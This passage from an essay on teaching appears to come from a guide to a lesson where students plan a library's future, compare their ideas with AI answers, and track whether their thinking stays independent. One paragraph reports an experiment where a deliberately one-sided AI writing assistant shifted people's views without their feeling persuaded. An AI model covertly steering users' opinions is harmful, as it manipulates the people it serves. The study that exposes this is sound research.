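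These experiments measured how many ideas people had, not how much they learned. Having more ideas may not lead to a better choice, as Rietzschel found with the psychology students. The lesson therefore needs a separate step for judging the ideas.

Writing privately also stops early speakers from influencing everyone else. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate facts, such as crime figures, several times. When students could see one another's estimates, the range narrowed but the group did not become more accurate. The risk is similar for opinions about a library, even though they are not numerical estimates. If the first student to speak suggests longer hours, a student thinking about the closed study room at the secondary school may never mention it.

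### Adding AI answers and comparing them

After pooling, the teacher adds Answers A, B and C and a fourth AI answer that assumes the opening hours had nothing to do with the fall in visits. The teacher chooses these answers by hand to make sure they differ in substance, because four chatbots asked the same question might all suggest longer opening hours.

The labels show students which answers came from AI. The teacher can add how many systems gave each recommendation and warn students not to count those systems as independent votes. Little direct evidence exists about labelling in lessons like this one. Labels may prejudice students for or against an answer, so the teacher could hide them during the comparisons and reveal them before students revise.

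Each student then compares six pairs of answers, some written by students and some by AI. The reasons they give must refer to the case. "A explains why loans held up and B doesn't" is acceptable, but "A is clearer" is not.

This is practice in evaluative judgement, the ability to judge the quality of one's own and others' work. The education researcher Royce Sadler explained in 1989 that to improve their work, students must have an idea of quality similar to the teacher's, compare their work with it, and know how to close the gap. Sadler thought that written criteria could not fully convey a standard, so students also need to see examples of different quality. A criterion such as "explains the evidence" may mean little to them until they notice that Answer B ignores the loans figure.

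In 2018, Joanna Tai and colleagues argued that universities should teach evaluative judgement deliberately. They discussed five common practices that can develop it: self-assessment, peer review, feedback, rubrics and exemplars (work that shows students what a standard looks like). In 2024, Margaret Bearman and colleagues extended the idea to AI. They wrote that students need to judge both what an AI system produces and how they work with it, and that an AI system might give them feedback on their judgements. Such feedback needs care, because students could learn to prefer whatever the AI system rates highly.

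Two trials have tested whether people learn by making comparisons. In 2018, Renske Bouwer and colleagues had 40 business students judge example essays for half an hour before writing their own. Half compared two essays at a time, and half applied a teacher's list of criteria to one essay at a time. When suggesting improvements, the students who compared essays commented relatively more on content and structure. Their own essays were somewhat better, but with 20 students in each group the difference was not statistically significant.

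Scott Bartholomew and colleagues ran a much larger trial with about 550 students in an introductory design course. Students who compared earlier students' statements of a design problem before writing their own wrote significantly better statements than those who did not. This is good evidence that comparing work can teach a standard. But these students saw examples before they wrote, the order the library lesson avoids, and their statements may have been more alike even though they were better.

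A teacher can get both benefits by using a different question for the early examples. The week before the library lesson, students could compare six answers about a swimming pool that is losing members. They would learn that a good answer explains the figures and can be proved wrong, without seeing any ideas about libraries.

### Revising and explaining the change

Students who never revise lose much of the value of comparing. Related evidence comes from research on peer instruction, in which students answer a question alone, discuss it and answer again. Michelle Smith and colleagues tested it on 350 genetics students in 2009. On average, 52 per cent were right at first and 68 per cent after discussion. When students then worked alone on a new question about the same idea, 73 per cent were right, so they had not just copied a neighbour. However, the genetics questions had right answers, and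 revising a library plan could make it worse.

In the final note, students must explain their revision. One might write, "I first wanted more events. I changed to longer hours because events don't explain why loans held up." Another might write, "I kept my plan for a homework room, but added a check on how many visitors were pupils." A student who can write only that the AI answer "sounded better" has probably not judged it.

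Students may not notice that AI has influenced their views unless they have a record of what they thought first. *Always Already Using AI* (Bauschard, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant designed to favour one side, and it shifted both the views in their writing and their answers to a later survey. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, observed that writing with the assistant did not really feel like being persuaded. Students should therefore write the note with their first answer in front of them, instead of relying on memory.

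### Measuring whether students still think independently

A teacher can't measure the variety of a class's ideas by grading essays one at a time, because twenty-four good essays may all make the same recommendation. Inoshita and colleagues call quality and similarity fundamentally different questions, and point out that one doesn't predict the other.

One measure is the number of distinct ideas students give before and after they see the AI answers. The teacher groups the first answers by both action and explanation, then groups the revised ones the same way. Suppose the results are as follows.

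| | Students giving each idea | Distinct ideas | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8, 5, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 9 | 6.7 |
| After AI | 14, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 3.2 |

By the formula given earlier, the effective number of ideas has roughly halved.

A fall in the number of ideas is not necessarily bad, because comparison should eliminate weak ones. If students dropped a weak idea, such as repainting the front door, the lesson worked. The teacher should check which ideas students dropped and what reasons they gave in their notes. The fall is more worrying if well-supported ideas were dropped and most students switched to an AI answer without giving a reason from the case.

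A second measure compares first answers with those of an earlier cohort, ideally one that answered the same question before chatbots became common. Both sets must contain the same number of answers, because 30 students will usually produce more ideas than 20. A colleague should sort the answers without knowing which year each came from. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the teacher can use a computer to mix the two sets, split them again at random and recount the ideas many times. If the random sets often differ as much as the real ones, the result is weak evidence of a change. Even a clear change might have another cause, such as a local campaign to save a library.

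Third, the teacher can occasionally set a new question for students to answer under supervision and without AI. Work done with AI can't replace this. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Access to GPT-4 raised performance by 48 per cent during practice, but students who had practised with it did 17 per cent worse than the comparison group on an exam without AI.

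AI access does not always cause such a fall. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a trial with 153 students learning to write mathematical proofs. Students with earlier access to AI scored 2.56 points higher on homework, but scores did not differ significantly on the next exam, which students took unaided. In both trials, assisted work made students look more capable than they were alone.

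For an open question, teachers should ask students working unaided for several plans as well as the best one, because a class might write better paragraphs each term while thinking of fewer possible causes.

### Grading an unusual idea fairly

Grading with a rubric can penalize variety in students' answers, even when the lesson is meant to protect it. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) found this in an experiment with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Italy. The students recommended ways to make alumni more aware of the university shop and more likely to use it. They were given access to ChatGPT, a short training game in causal reasoning, both or neither. The game taught them to explain why a plan should work and what would show that it didn't.

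Without ChatGPT or the reasoning game, students scored an estimated 2.09 on a five-point scale. ChatGPT raised scores by 0.86 points but had little effect on how much ideas differed between students. The reasoning game made ideas more varied, even when students also had ChatGPT, but it did not improve scores. The graders gave lower marks to more unusual answers, and to answers in which students explained mechanisms or described what would prove their ideas wrong.

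The study is limited because the researchers assigned whole classes to each condition and had only 13 classes. Several authors also worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Some of the unusual answers may have deserved their low marks, since an unconventional plan for selling sweatshirts can be a bad plan. But OpenAI's summary, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), acknowledges that a traditional rubric can overlook an idea that no other student had.

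For the library question, a fairer rubric would reward what makes an answer convincing:

- three marks for explaining both the fall in visits and the steady loans;
- three for naming the main assumption and a way to check it;
- two for a plan that the library could carry out with £40,000;
- two for a note that explains any change, or the decision not to change.

Suppose a student proposes a supervised homework room in the library. She argues that many of the missing visitors were teenagers who came to study and seldom borrowed books, suggests asking the school how many pupils have lost a place to study, and gives a realistic cost for a supervisor. Her answer can earn full marks even if nobody else thought of it. A proposal to repaint the front door would earn few marks even if it were original.

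A grader who takes marks off the homework room answer should have to identify a factual error or an unsupported assumption, not just say that the answer wasn't expected. Another grader should also read unusual answers, because people are likely to disagree about them. In the Bocconi experiment, graders agreed more about answers that students had written with ChatGPT, but that doesn't mean those answers were better.

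Teachers could also reward originality directly, but this might encourage students to be odd for the sake of it. Matthew Kay, a teacher in Philadelphia, describes a gentler approach in ASCD's *Protecting Productive Struggle in Writing* (2026). His department celebrates original story ideas before students begin drafting, then invites students to explain how their ideas changed. During pooling in the library lesson, the teacher could likewise point out an explanation that only one student considered.

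Giving marks for the note also means grading something other than the finished plan. The philosopher Sasha Mudd defends this broader view of education in "Beyond Technocentrism", a November 2026 paper described in SmarterArticles' *The Output Standard* (2026). Mudd criticizes the "output standard", the practice of judging thinking only by its products.

Mudd argues that this standard spreads in four steps. An institution first measures an activity such as writing, then describes it by what it produces. If a machine can make the product more cheaply, the human activity starts to look like waste. Finally, the institution keeps measuring only the products, which still look good, so it cannot notice what it has lost.

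Drawing on Immanuel Kant, Mudd says that people acquire judgement by exercising it, giving reasons and answering criticism. Repeated practice also forms character, including a willingness to be wrong and to take responsibility. On this view, even if a chatbot's essay is as good as a student's, it cannot replace writing one, because the student needs the practice.

The argument is persuasive about schools but applies less well to the council, which is paying for a working library and reasonably cares mainly about the result. It also doesn't establish which parts of an activity are worth keeping, so someone could use it to defend copying essays out by hand. The economist Johan Fourie is more specific in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, dividing writing into separate tasks and arguing that easier drafting can help authors test more versions of an argument. But an author who lets AI put the problem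 into words for the first time may become a worse judge, even if the text improves. The lesson has students do that first task themselves and allows more help with later wording.

### Objections to unaided work

The students who most need help may have nothing to write in the first 15 minutes. Akgun and Toker cite research which found that "thinking before Googling" most helped people who already knew something about the subject. A student who has never used a library may just learn that the task is too hard.

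A few printed prompts could help, such as "Who used to come after five?" and "What can people do in a library besides borrow books?" *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021) combined 118 comparisons from 33 articles and found no significant difference in later learning between students who had support during a first attempt and those who did not. This suggests that teachers can offer some support without reducing later learning much, though it doesn't show that support helps struggling students.

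The support does not have to come from AI. In a second study with 78 students, Akgun and Toker compared a fixed list of questions with an AI coach that adapted its questions to each student. Average test scores, 85.7 and 83.6, did not differ significantly. If a teacher uses AI, asking it for questions is probably safer than asking it for ideas. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports that an AI system's questions broadened people's ideas. Its suggestions narrowed their ideas when they listed uses for an object, but not when they designed products.

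Withholding help can also be fairer to weaker students than it looks. Kay worries that if AI becomes the usual first step, confident writers will keep inventing their own stories while struggling writers build on prepackaged ones. His example is a Google search for "story ideas", which gave everyone who tried it the same list.

Students may also become attached to their own first ideas. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* provides some evidence. Given half an hour to write about a town's response to pollution, people who worked without AI scored 4.41 on a measure of one-sided argument, compared with 3.42 for those who got AI near the end, although both groups made about the same number of arguments. This supports the lesson's order, in which students write first and then have to consider other answers. The teacher can strengthen the effect by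 having students defend an answer they did not choose.

Having students work unaided also takes time. The whole lesson takes 75 minutes on one question, and rushing it could defeat the purpose, since people in the pollution study gained little from late access to AI when time was short. A teacher with little time could do the private answers and pooling properly and leave the AI comparison for another day. Teachers could reasonably use the full sequence a few times a term rather than for every piece of homework.

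Teachers can easily keep students from using AI during 15 minutes of work on paper in class, but doing so at home is nearly impossible. Bauschard notes that the AI Assessment Scale, which hundreds of institutions use, reserves its "No AI" level for supervised tasks. Chatbots' study modes, which offer guiding questions instead of answers, are usually optional, and students can switch to the ordinary mode with one click. Teachers should therefore treat homework as AI-assisted and judge students' independence only by what they do in class.

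AI may widen the range of ideas among students who would otherwise repeat the same one. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes an experiment in which ten AI personas generated 300 story plots. Writers who were given these plots wrote stories that were about as varied as those written without AI. This supports including AI in the lesson and varying the instructions behind the four AI answers. It is weaker support for letting students start with a chatbot at home, where many will type similar requests and get similar replies.

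The hardest objection to answer comes from Bauschard himself, who argues that students have no AI-free starting point because AI already influences what interests them, how they express themselves and what they expect. Even a student who writes every word may have chosen from three arguments that a chatbot proposed. A student who rejects all three is still influenced by them if they organize the essay around answering them.

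Bauschard accepts that people have always taken ideas from books, teachers and friends, but he thinks AI's influence is larger and more uniform. If so, independence is a matter of degree, and a teacher can still increase it. The private answer could include one observation from the student's own life, such as where their friends go after school now that the library closes at five. A chatbot is unlikely to have supplied that observation, and it could lead to an explanation no one else in the class has considered.

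But if AI had already narrowed every student's ideas in the same way, the count might barely change after students saw the AI answers. Their first answers would seem independent because they wrote them alone, but those answers would already be similar. Teachers could detect the shift by comparing them with an earlier cohort's answers, but only if they had kept the old work.
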